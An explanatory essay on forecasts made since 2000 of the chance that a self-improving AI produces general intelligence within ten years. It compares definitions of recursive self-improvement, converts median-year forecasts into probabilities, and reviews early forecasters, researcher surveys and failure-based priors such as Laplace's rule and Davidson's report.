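# The probability of self-improving general AI within ten years: forecasts and their reasoning since 2000

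## What exactly is being forecast?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves its own design or builds a better successor, which does the same in turn, with little or no human contribution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Since about 2000, researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that RSI will produce AGI anywhere in the world within roughly ten years. For most of that time, their estimates were low. In 2026, some well-informed forecasters think the early steps are a year or two away, while others still give timelines of decades. The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people using the same words for different events.

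### Good's argument, and what counts as self-improvement

The idea goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

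Most of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine better than people at everything intellectual is better than people at designing machines. The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend. The better machine must in turn design a still better one, and Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good leaves this step implicit. Each round also must not be so much harder than the last that the gains dwindle. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's sentence as an example of treating automation as enough for an explosion. In their models, automation can happen without an explosion, either because ideas get harder to find or because a scarce input, such as computing power, slows the loop.

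Good's argument also starts with a machine that already exceeds people, and doesn't explain how anyone built it. The event being forecast here starts with a system that falls short of general intelligence but is good enough at AI research to improve itself to that level. Around 2000 people called such a starting program a "seed AI". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places recursive improvement after AGI, as one of four pathways to superintelligence alongside scaling, new paradigms and large collectives of AI agents. If people build AGI by hand and it then improves itself explosively, Good will have been right, but RSI will not have produced AGI.

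Current definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) differ too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) describes an AI system that creates a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy, but a system could meet it by building a single successor no better than itself. That would not meet Conitzer's definition, which requires repeated improvement.

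Definitions of RSI also differ in how much of the work people may still do. Conitzer recounts joining a working group in October 2026 at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense, and its members soon realised they had to be clearer about what they meant by RSI. It could include cases where people still do some steps while AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer thinks is already happening, or only cases where AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve the next step. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to humans doing none, including loops that only speed progress up by some multiple or that soon fizzle out. RSI has already begun under Ord's definition, so its ten-year probability is 100%, but under Anthropic's usage "we are not there yet" and the probability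 is an open question.

### AGI, automated research and acceleration

Forecasts under headings like "AI timelines" run together at least three events.

*AGI by any route* is the broadest category. It includes AGI whether engineers reach it by training bigger models, finding a new idea or handing the work to machines.

*Full automation of AI research* concerns whether AI can do the work of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs well past that point. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers tests based on what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an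 AI so good at writing software that the leading AI company, if it had to choose between the two, would keep using AI for coding and let its human programmers go. A company reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, which covers all of research, when it would prefer automated researchers with no people to the world's best human researchers with no AI. Because this test compares AI alone with people alone, a company could pass it while its people were still contributing.

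AI research could be automated before or after AGI arrives. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give four reasons why AI research might be automated before most other work: it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it brings a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which matter for AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy, and warn that the narrow ones might advance rapidly while the broad ones lag. AGI could do AI research more or less by definition, but if it cost more to run than the researchers it replaced, AI research would not yet be automatable at equal cost.

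*Self-sustaining acceleration*, as Cunningham and colleagues use the term, means that AI systems are sufficient to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If AI software doubled in efficiency in 12 months, then in 9, then in under 7, with the same staff and the same chips, that would qualify. If the doublings took 12 months, then 15, then 19, AI would still be improving AI, but progress would be slowing. Which pattern real AI research would follow is much disputed. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration, and may not even be necessary for it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a case in which the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks forever without reaching zero. Progress can still accelerate, provided that this share shrinks fast enough and the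 amount of AI labour each chip supplies grows fast enough.

"Intelligence explosion" usually means a strong form of this acceleration, but authors disagree about how strong. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Ord shows that there are intermediate cases. If an AI system's capability $A$ improves at a rate proportional to $A$, it grows exponentially. If it improves at the rate $A \log A$, it eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite on every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, since the model will stop applying first. A forecaster could therefore consistently consider an explosion likely in Chan's sense and impossible in Cunningham's.

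The event with the ten-year odds needs a self-improving route and a general result. Its probability is a product:

$$P(\text{AGI through RSI}) = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{RSI was the route} \mid \text{AGI}),$$

with every term referring to the same ten years. The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the probability of AGI by any route is a ceiling. Someone who gives AGI 10% and AGI through self-improvement 15% has made a mistake, whatever the evidence.

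Self-improving AGI does not require a sudden explosion, though. Consider a hypothetical case in which the first self-improving system is four doublings of capability short of AGI, and the doublings take 12, 15, 19 and 24 months. Progress slows throughout, but the system still reaches AGI after 70 months, a little under six years. Arguments that an explosion is unlikely are therefore only partial arguments against self-improving AGI. They are strongest if self-improvement would have to start far below general intelligence.

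### From a median year to a ten-year probability

Forecasters rarely state the chance of an event within ten years. More often they give a median year, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Converting a median year into a ten-year chance requires an assumption about the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

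The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. The chance that nothing has happened yet then decays like a radioactive sample, with the median as its half-life. If the median is $M$ years away, the probability of the event within $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1 - 2^{-T/M}.$$

If the median forecast is 40 years away and the hazard is constant, at about 1.7% a year, the probability that the event has not happened after ten years is $2^{-1/4}$, or 84%. The probability that it happens within ten years is therefore about 16%.

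That 16% is for AGI by any route. If we assume, for illustration, a 25% chance that AGI would come through self-improvement, multiplying the two gives a 4% chance of self-improving AGI within ten years. So someone who gives that 4% forecast may hold exactly the same view as someone whose median for AGI is 40 years away.

A constant hazard poorly describes a technology that still lacks necessary parts. If computing power, methods and money accumulate, the event is less likely next year than in thirty years' time, and more of the probability before the median falls in the later years. With the median fixed at 40 years, the probability for the first decade must then be below 16%. If the hazard starts at zero and rises linearly, the exponent in the formula becomes $-(T/M)^2$, the ten-year probability drops to about 4%, and multiplying it by the invented 25% now gives about 1%.

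| Median, years away | Ten-year probability, constant hazard | Ten-year probability, hazard rising steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 94% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 16% | 4% |
| 80 | 8% | 1% |

If the median is less than ten years away, a rising hazard instead gives a higher ten-year probability than a constant one. The rising hazard overtakes the constant one halfway to the median and keeps increasing, so it adds more probability between the median and year ten.

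The hazard could also fall. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that progress under the current paradigm will run into natural limits by the end of the decade, and Anthropic describes a scenario, which it considers unlikely, where shortages of chips or energy make progress level off. Someone who thinks that today's methods will either succeed soon or stall for a generation could put 35% on the next ten years and still hold a 40-year median. Strictly, a median 40 years away rules out only a ten-year probability above 50%. A ten-year figure stated directly by a forecaster is therefore far more useful than one converted from a median.

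Some medians are also conditional on AGI ever arriving. If a forecaster gives a 40-year median on that condition but thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, the probability of AGI within ten years, assuming a constant hazard, falls from 16% to 13%.

There is equal reason to doubt the 25%. It has to be the probability that AGI came through self-improvement *given that it came within ten years*. This may be well above the probability over all time, since AI doing AI research is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AGI so soon. The figure also depends on how much human work the definition of RSI allows. In the future that Anthropic considers most likely, AI does a large part of AI development while people set the research directions and judge the results. If AGI were developed this way, Ord would count it as a product of RSI, but Anthropic's definition would exclude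 it. The choice of definition could move the 25% most of the way to 100% or to zero without any change in what people expect to happen.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a conditional forecast. It gives the odds in worlds where companies and governments do not choose to hold AI back, and leaves open how likely those worlds are. An unconditional forecast has to average over both kinds of world. If an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown itself has a 30% chance, the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. (The numbers are invented.)

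The gap between the two figures depends on whether a slowdown is a realistic possibility. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that collective action by the labs or by governments would lengthen the timelines he discusses. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it cautions that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

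A deliberate slowdown may be more likely if technical progress is fast, because the case for stopping automated research grows stronger the closer it appears to be. A forecast that assumes only "no deliberate slowdown" must still allow for unplanned delays, such as a sudden shortage of chips or electricity. If governments do impose a pause, that conditional forecast becomes void, and nobody can score it as right or wrong.

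## What odds were given between 2000 and 2012, and why were most of them low?

Hardly anyone between 2000 and 2012 published a ten-year probability for self-improving AI. Instead, people gave a range of dates, made a bet, answered a conference poll, or named the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Most of these answers imply a low probability within ten years, even for several people known as optimists.

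### The early dates

The best-known forecast window predates this period. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave fixed years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

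Vinge was forecasting the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human. He counted AI as one route, along with large computer networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvements to the human mind. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building an AI from scratch. In his account, as in Good's, the runaway growth in intelligence comes only after greater-than-human intelligence exists, so his forecast window covers much more than a self-improving program.

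Vinge based his dates largely on the steady growth of computer hardware, and he described how they could prove wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the computers of the early 1990s might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress might then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and the runaway would never start. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) kept the same window and called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

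Eliezer Yudkowsky's dates were earlier and specifically concerned self-improving AI. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that intended to build a seed AI itself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, for finishing the program, but warned that the target was not the most likely date. He set it as a deadline because he wanted the AI to arrive before more destructive technologies.

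He made his actual forecasts a year later. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes the 2001 estimate that the Institute's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The original passage called this only a guess, heavily dependent on funding. In a mailing-list message that October, *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001), Yudkowsky described a probability curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming that world events went on more or less as usual and that the Singularity Institute existed. Three months later, his *Re: When Singularity?* (2002) kept the same outer limits but extended the more likely years to 2008–2015.

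He had not always expected it so soon. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, a collection of forecasts by a research group, includes a calculation of his from 1996 that gave 2021, and a correspondent on the mailing list remembered him saying 2035 and then 2025. In Yudkowsky's *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), he explained the change:

- He had stopped imagining that the whole human race would have to pool its computing power, and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", meaning a cluster of ordinary computers.
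- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons are slow, at about 200 cycles a second, so he argued that the brain needs enormous parallelism for work that a fast chip could do one step at a time.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
- He used to ask how absurd it was to think he would ever draw Social Security. Now he asked when he would have to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity.

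Planning around a deadline is a good reason to look at the early end of the range, but it isn't evidence that AI will arrive then. The argument about neurons, if correct, removes an obstacle but doesn't provide a design. Yudkowsky said his main reason was his belief that he knew how to build a seed AI, which no outsider could check. Garfinkel notes that in 2005 Yudkowsky still thought a few brilliant people with the right theory could build one, and that his technical work from those years has had little clear use in AI since. Yudkowsky later disowned his early writings.

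### Optimists with distant dates

In April 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet through the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor claimed that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. Kurzweil bet against him. The money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

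*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out a demanding version of the test. Three judges each interview three people and one computer, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

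AGI could arrive well before anyone wins this bet. Kurzweil (2002) observed in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that a computer would have to invent a human life story and defend it, which is harder than defending a true one, and concluded that it would need to surpass human intelligence to pass as human. The rules also allow any method of building the machine. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil expected researchers to succeed by reverse-engineering the human brain. If they did, he would win, but AGI would not have come from self-improvement.

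The reasoning of Kurzweil, the most famous optimist of the period, did not support an early arrival either. He argued that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 rate. The three decades would contribute 20, 40 and 80 years' worth, so only a seventh of the progress would come by 2012.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more guarded. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1997) argued from estimates of the brain's processing power and the expected growth of hardware that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. The paper appeared in a journal in 1998, and Bostrom added postscripts until 2008, when, according to AI Impacts, he wrote that he did not put the probability above half. In a 2000 paper, he had asked readers only to take seriously the prospect of human-level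 AI before 2050, which is consistent with thinking that it will probably not arrive by then.

### What AI researchers answered

The early forecasts came from a small group who wrote about the subject because they expected something dramatic. Other researchers were far less hopeful. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. A poll there asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41% chose "more than fifty years" and 41% chose "never".

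Those percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't convert into a probability. The question was also about machines simulating *every* aspect of human intelligence, and a program could be excellent at AI research, and improve itself for years, without doing that. Still, a respondent who thought machines would never do it probably gave self-improving AGI little chance by 2016.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a response to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but called this less likely than commonly supposed.

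People who worked on general intelligence gave earlier dates. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in 2011. The median answers for a machine that could pass the Turing test were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. This group was bound to lean early, since few people go to such a conference if they think the goal is hopeless, yet its median for the following decade was still only about 10%.

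In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers a standard list of questions. The first was by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. He then asked how likely such a machine was to modify itself "up to massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, days or less than five years.

Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* (2011) gives Littman's answers as 2050, 2062 and 2112. Littman specialised in reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, and at the time chaired the computer science department at Rutgers University. He also expected a proof in 2050 that P=NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. He had run a similar survey among his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, and thought such surveys revealed more about the researchers' state of mind than about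 the future.

Littman put the probability of rapid self-modification at "epsilon (essentially zero)". Kruel also asked about a machine running at human speed with a fast internet connection. Littman gave it essentially no chance of reaching superhuman intelligence within days, but a 1% chance of doing so in under five years, because five years at least leaves time for some experiments.

Littman gave that "epsilon" in answer to Kruel's question about how fast a machine already at human level would improve further, so it would be a mistake to quote it as his probability of AGI through RSI. Kruel did not ask him how likely a weaker program was to improve itself up to human level, and his low odds for that have to be inferred mostly from his late dates for human-level AI.

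Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, gave Kruel much earlier dates for AGI in 2011: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. But he thought that people who understood a human-level machine were more likely than the machine itself to scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would improve itself after that. He said nobody knew how fast that self-improvement would go.

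The table converts these forecasts into rough ten-year probabilities.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | Singularity, by way of seed AI | about 50% |
| Vinge, July 2010 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any of several routes | about 45% |
| Kurzweil, April 2002 | A computer passes the wager's Turing test | 9–22% |
| Bostrom, 2008 | Superhuman AI | at most 10–24% |
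| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI | about 20% |
| Median of the AGI conference survey, 2009 | A machine passes the Turing test | just under 10% |
| Littman, 2011 | Human-level AI | at most 1–3% |

Every row depends on an assumption. Yudkowsky did not explain whether his 5% was the chance of arrival in a single year or at any time after it, but about half of the curve falls within ten years either way. The figure for Vinge is based on reading "surprised" as a 10% chance of arrival after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the twenty years that remained. The ranges for Kurzweil and Bostrom come from the rising and constant hazard rates in the previous section, with 2029 as Kurzweil's median and a 50% chance by the end of 2033 as Bostrom's upper limit. Littman's 10% by 2050 implies a chance of at most 2.7% in the first ten years if the hazard never falls before 2050, and 0.7% if it rises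 steadily from zero.

Only Yudkowsky's figure is for the self-improving route. Legg's and Littman's figures cover human-level AI by any route, so they are upper bounds on the probability of AGI through RSI. The rows for superhuman AI and the wager's test are not strict upper bounds, because both events require more than AGI, but they are close to upper bounds unless AGI arrives years before the harder event.

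### Broken promises and a missing theory

The doubters had different reasons, which bear differently on self-improvement. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued partly from history. Programs of the 1950s played checkers and proved geometry theorems, and some researchers took this as the beginning of machine intelligence, but more failures than successes followed. In the 1980s investors put large sums into expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists. These worked only in narrow, rigid domains, and many companies built on them collapsed.

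Kurzweil accepted this account of expert systems but replied that much criticism of AI applied only to that method, which relied on logical rules. He argued that the core strength of human intelligence is recognising patterns, and that future machines would use parallel, self-organising methods modelled on the brain. He also thought Kapor had overlooked hundreds of narrow uses of AI already in operation.

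That is a reasonable answer to someone who infers from the failure of expert systems that *no* method will work, but it gives much less support for a predicted date. Enthusiasts had also believed in expert systems, and a different method can fail for different reasons.

Another reason for low odds was that nobody had a theory of general intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala's review of AI predictions cites the physicist David Deutsch's 2012 claim that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Kurzweil planned to copy the brain's methods, but Kapor said it was "an assumption, not a result" that running the right algorithms on brain-like networks would be enough to reproduce what people do when they are conscious.

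One reply was that engineers could do without a theory. The same review gives the example of scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, a proposal that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had worked out in 2008. An accurate enough simulation should think even if nobody understands why.

In his debates with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky replied that the missing theory could not be very large. As Garfinkel summarises the argument, a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look very complicated compared with a computer operating system, and natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. Yudkowsky pictured a small team having a few deep insights, going to a basement and writing an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

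Garfinkel finds these arguments very weak support for such a specific story, and he is right about the timing. Natural selection produced brains without a theory, but it took hundreds of millions of years. A short genome shows that a compact description of a brain exists, given a body to grow it in, but not how long people would take to find an equivalent program. The arguments count against the view that AGI will never be built, but someone who doubted only that it would arrive within ten years could accept all of them. Brain scanning, even if it succeeded, would be a different route to AGI, one that doesn't involve self-improvement.

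### Software that lags behind hardware

In the essay *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the belief that faster chips would lead to superintelligence. He argued that hardware was improving exponentially but software was doing something like the reverse, with programs becoming slower and more bloated as machines got faster. A small error could also crash a large program. Even a computer with vast processing power would have to run software written by people, who were not getting much better at writing it.

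Vinge had already conceded part of this. He expected the software for a machine mind to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought the mind would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil replied to Lanier in 2001 that software was improving too, citing speech recognition programs, which had become far cheaper while their vocabulary and accuracy grew.

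Lanier's objection matters more for a seed AI than for most other routes to AGI, because a seed AI's purpose is to write better software. If people could barely keep a large program working, they were poorly equipped to write one that could redesign itself. They would still have to write the first version themselves, although an advocate could argue that the limits of human programmers may no longer apply once such a program exists. Kurzweil's example does little to answer the objection, because speech recognition was improving through many years of human work on one task.

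### Bodies and experience

Kapor's main argument was that a computer would lack much of what people know. People's bodies, senses and feelings shape what they are able to think, and most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Kurzweil proposed to give a machine knowledge by having it read scanned books, but books leave out this tacit knowledge. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts, but he expected a good judge to expose it by asking about experience.

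Kurzweil thought the point about book learning was Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people and by observing enormous amounts of human interaction over the web. He agreed that emotion was the most complex thing to get right, and thought researchers could understand it by studying the brain. The Turing test measures only performance, so to pass, a machine would have to model itself and people well, whether or not it was conscious.

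IBM's Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The win didn't contradict Kapor's argument, because nine years earlier he had classed the quiz show among the easier tasks for a machine.

Kapor's case is a serious argument about the wager, but it has much less force against self-improving AI. A program could design better learning algorithms without being able to describe the taste of an orange to a sceptical judge. It might even become able to find its own ways of acquiring tacit knowledge. Kapor's view gives a strong reason to doubt that the final system would match people in everything, but only a weak reason to doubt that self-improvement could start.

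Littman's version is harder to rebut. He doubted that intelligence is something "that can be turbocharged by introspection", because it "involves experimenting with the world and seeing what works". He argued that any model of the world is an approximation, good for proposing solutions but not for evaluating them. This applies to AI research too, since a researcher has to build a new design and try it out.

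One reader replied under the interview that a machine with enough computing power could work out physics from very little data, and that many engineering problems are limited only by computation. Another pointed out that the machine would also need information about its current surroundings, down to the bacteria and the available chemicals, and that it couldn't derive this from first principles without replaying the evolution of the Earth.

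Experiments in AI research run on computers, so they take time and hardware but don't depend on slow natural processes such as crop growth. Littman's argument therefore makes a leap within hours implausible, but it is much weaker against improvement over ten years. His own estimates fit this pattern, rising from essentially zero for days to 1% for five years.

### Could a program work out how to improve itself?

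In the comments under the Littman interview, Kruel himself raised the most direct doubt about self-improvement. He asked how a machine at one level of intelligence could know how to reach the next. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical paper that restated Good's argument, was by then the most developed account of the opposing view.

He argued, roughly, that before an AI tries to improve itself, it has to judge whether the improvement is worth the resources. For a very large step, comparable to the gap between chimpanzees and people, it would need to know where the better design lies, how to recognise it, and how long the search will take. A less intelligent mind, in his view, cannot know these things. He wrote that conceptual revolutions are scattered across the space of possible designs, with nothing to mark where they are, and become rarer as the search goes on. An AI might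 therefore have to find the next level by luck, as people did with many of their own discoveries.

Kruel also doubted that more intelligence would help much beyond a certain point. He asked whether Marilyn vos Savant, famous for her extremely high IQ, would be proportionally more likely to take over the world than somebody with an IQ of 115. If she wouldn't, the returns to intelligence may diminish quickly, perhaps not far above the human level.

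Commenters criticized the comparison. One wrote that the difference between vos Savant and an average person is tiny in absolute terms, so we can learn little from it about much larger differences. The same commenter thought an AI could at least roughly estimate its current level and what an improvement would require.

Others argued that humans must be close to the *minimum* intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, since otherwise our ancestors would have built one sooner. That would leave a lot of room for greater intelligence. But the date civilisation began is poor evidence of how much room there is, because people spent many thousands of years in near stagnation after they had evolved the necessary brains. Another commenter noted that discoveries make further discoveries more likely, so the late start could reflect early bad luck.

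Kruel accepted that an AI could judge small improvements, because it could alter its design, test the result and keep what worked. He denied only that it could work out how to reach a whole new level in one step. Yet a long series of small, tested improvements is still self-improvement, and a system that starts modestly below human level may not need a conceptual revolution to close the gap. Whether small steps would add up to general intelligence, and do so within ten years, depends on how much harder each one makes the next, which nobody in these exchanges had measured.

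## Can past failure, or a long list of requirements, justify a very low probability?

Most low forecasts from before 2012 rested on judgement. Other people have tried to calculate the probability, either by inferring it from the decades of failed attempts to build AGI or by listing everything that would have to happen first and multiplying the probabilities together. If either method worked, a sceptic could justify a ten-year probability of 1% or less without settling any argument about how minds or programs work.

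### Odds from a record of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to an event that has never happened.

Suppose every year of AI research has the same chance of producing AGI, but nobody knows what that chance is. Before the research starts, someone puts the chance for the first year at $p$. If $p$ is 1/300, they are reasoning as if they had already watched 300 imaginary years, exactly one of which succeeded. Each real year of failure adds one to the total, so after $n$ failures the chance for the next year is

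$$\frac{1}{1/p + n}.$$

The chance that the next year fails too is therefore $(1/p + n - 1)/(1/p + n)$. If it does fail, both the top and the bottom of this fraction go up by one for the year after. Multiplying the fractions for $m$ years, each bottom cancels the next top, and the chance of $m$ more failures comes to $(1/p - 1 + n)/(1/p - 1 + n + m)$. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within $m$ years:

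$$P = \frac{m}{1/p - 1 + n + m}.$$

Laplace's own version sets $p$ at 1/2 to express complete ignorance. Most accounts date the field of AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so $n$ is 44 in 2000 and 70 at the end of 2026.

| Date of forecast | Ten-year probability, $p$ = 1/2 | Ten-year probability, $p$ = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 91% | 3.2% |
| 2000 | 18% | 2.8% |
| End of 2026 | 12% | 2.6% |

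If $p$ is 1/2, the first few decades of failure lower the probability dramatically, and later decades lower it much less. Seventy years of failure barely lower it if $p$ is 1/300, because someone who expected to wait centuries isn't surprised by seventy years without success.

Past failure alone can't justify a very low probability. Under this rule, starting from a first-year chance of 1/2, it would take 989 years of failure to bring the ten-year probability down to 1%. Anyone who used the rule to reach 1% in 2000 must have assumed a first-year chance of about 1/950 in 1956, which implies that AGI would probably take more than nine centuries. That assumption might be reasonable, but it needs its own argument.

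### Choosing the first-year chance

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to supply that argument. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, hearing only once a year how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, and asks what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

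Forecasts based on past failure should not start with a 1/2 chance of success in the first year, because that implies a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of the Dartmouth workshop, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With the same 1/2 chance for the first trial, the 91% becomes 83% if trials last two years and 99% if they last a month.

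Davidson instead looks for projects comparable to AGI and asks what first-year chance would have suited them:

- *Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.* He lists 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. This suggests 1/50 on an optimistic reading. A more conservative reading, which allows for the fact that he picked successful fields, suggests 1/300.
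- *Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020.* If every one of them had a first-year chance above 1/100, the method would predict implausibly many transformative inventions per decade.
- *Inventions that transformed work and society.* Assuming that there have been two in history, he gets an upper limit of 1/130.
- *Notable mathematical conjectures.* Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year. He has the best data for this comparison but thinks it the least relevant.

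He considers all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. For AGI by the end of 2036, after 64 years of failure and with 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. The ends of his range give 1.5% and 9%.

A sceptic could also count from an earlier date, since people were trying to save themselves work long before they had computers. Starting in 5000 BC lowers the probability for 2036 to about 0.2%, almost regardless of $p$. Davidson considers this misleading, because technology advanced very little in an ordinary ancient year. He tries weighting each year by population, by economic growth and by technical progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 140 to 220 modern years, and with $p$ at 1/300 the probability rises back to about 3%.

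### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting each calendar year since 1956 as one trial gives a year with a few dozen AI researchers the same weight as a year with many thousands. That can't be right if research is what produces AGI, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI to date.

He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown at about 11% a year, if the number of peer-reviewed papers is a good guide, and so has had about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to come as about 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. More past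 failures lower the result and more future trials raise it, but when $p$ is small the future trials matter more.

If AI systems begin to do research, they could add researcher-years far faster than a growing human workforce. By Davidson's method, a tenfold rise in cumulative researcher-years from the level at the end of 2026 would give a roughly 10% chance of AGI, whether the rise took two years or twenty. Davidson does not draw this implication for self-improvement himself.

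His other measure is computing power, which many people in the field think drives progress. Both the price of computing and the willingness to pay for it had been changing rapidly. On this measure, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To set the chance per trial, he needs to know how much computing is equivalent to one unit of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The computing needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total research effort roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

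The central result is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Adding rough estimates of the computing done by brains and by evolution raises the central figure for this measure to 15%.

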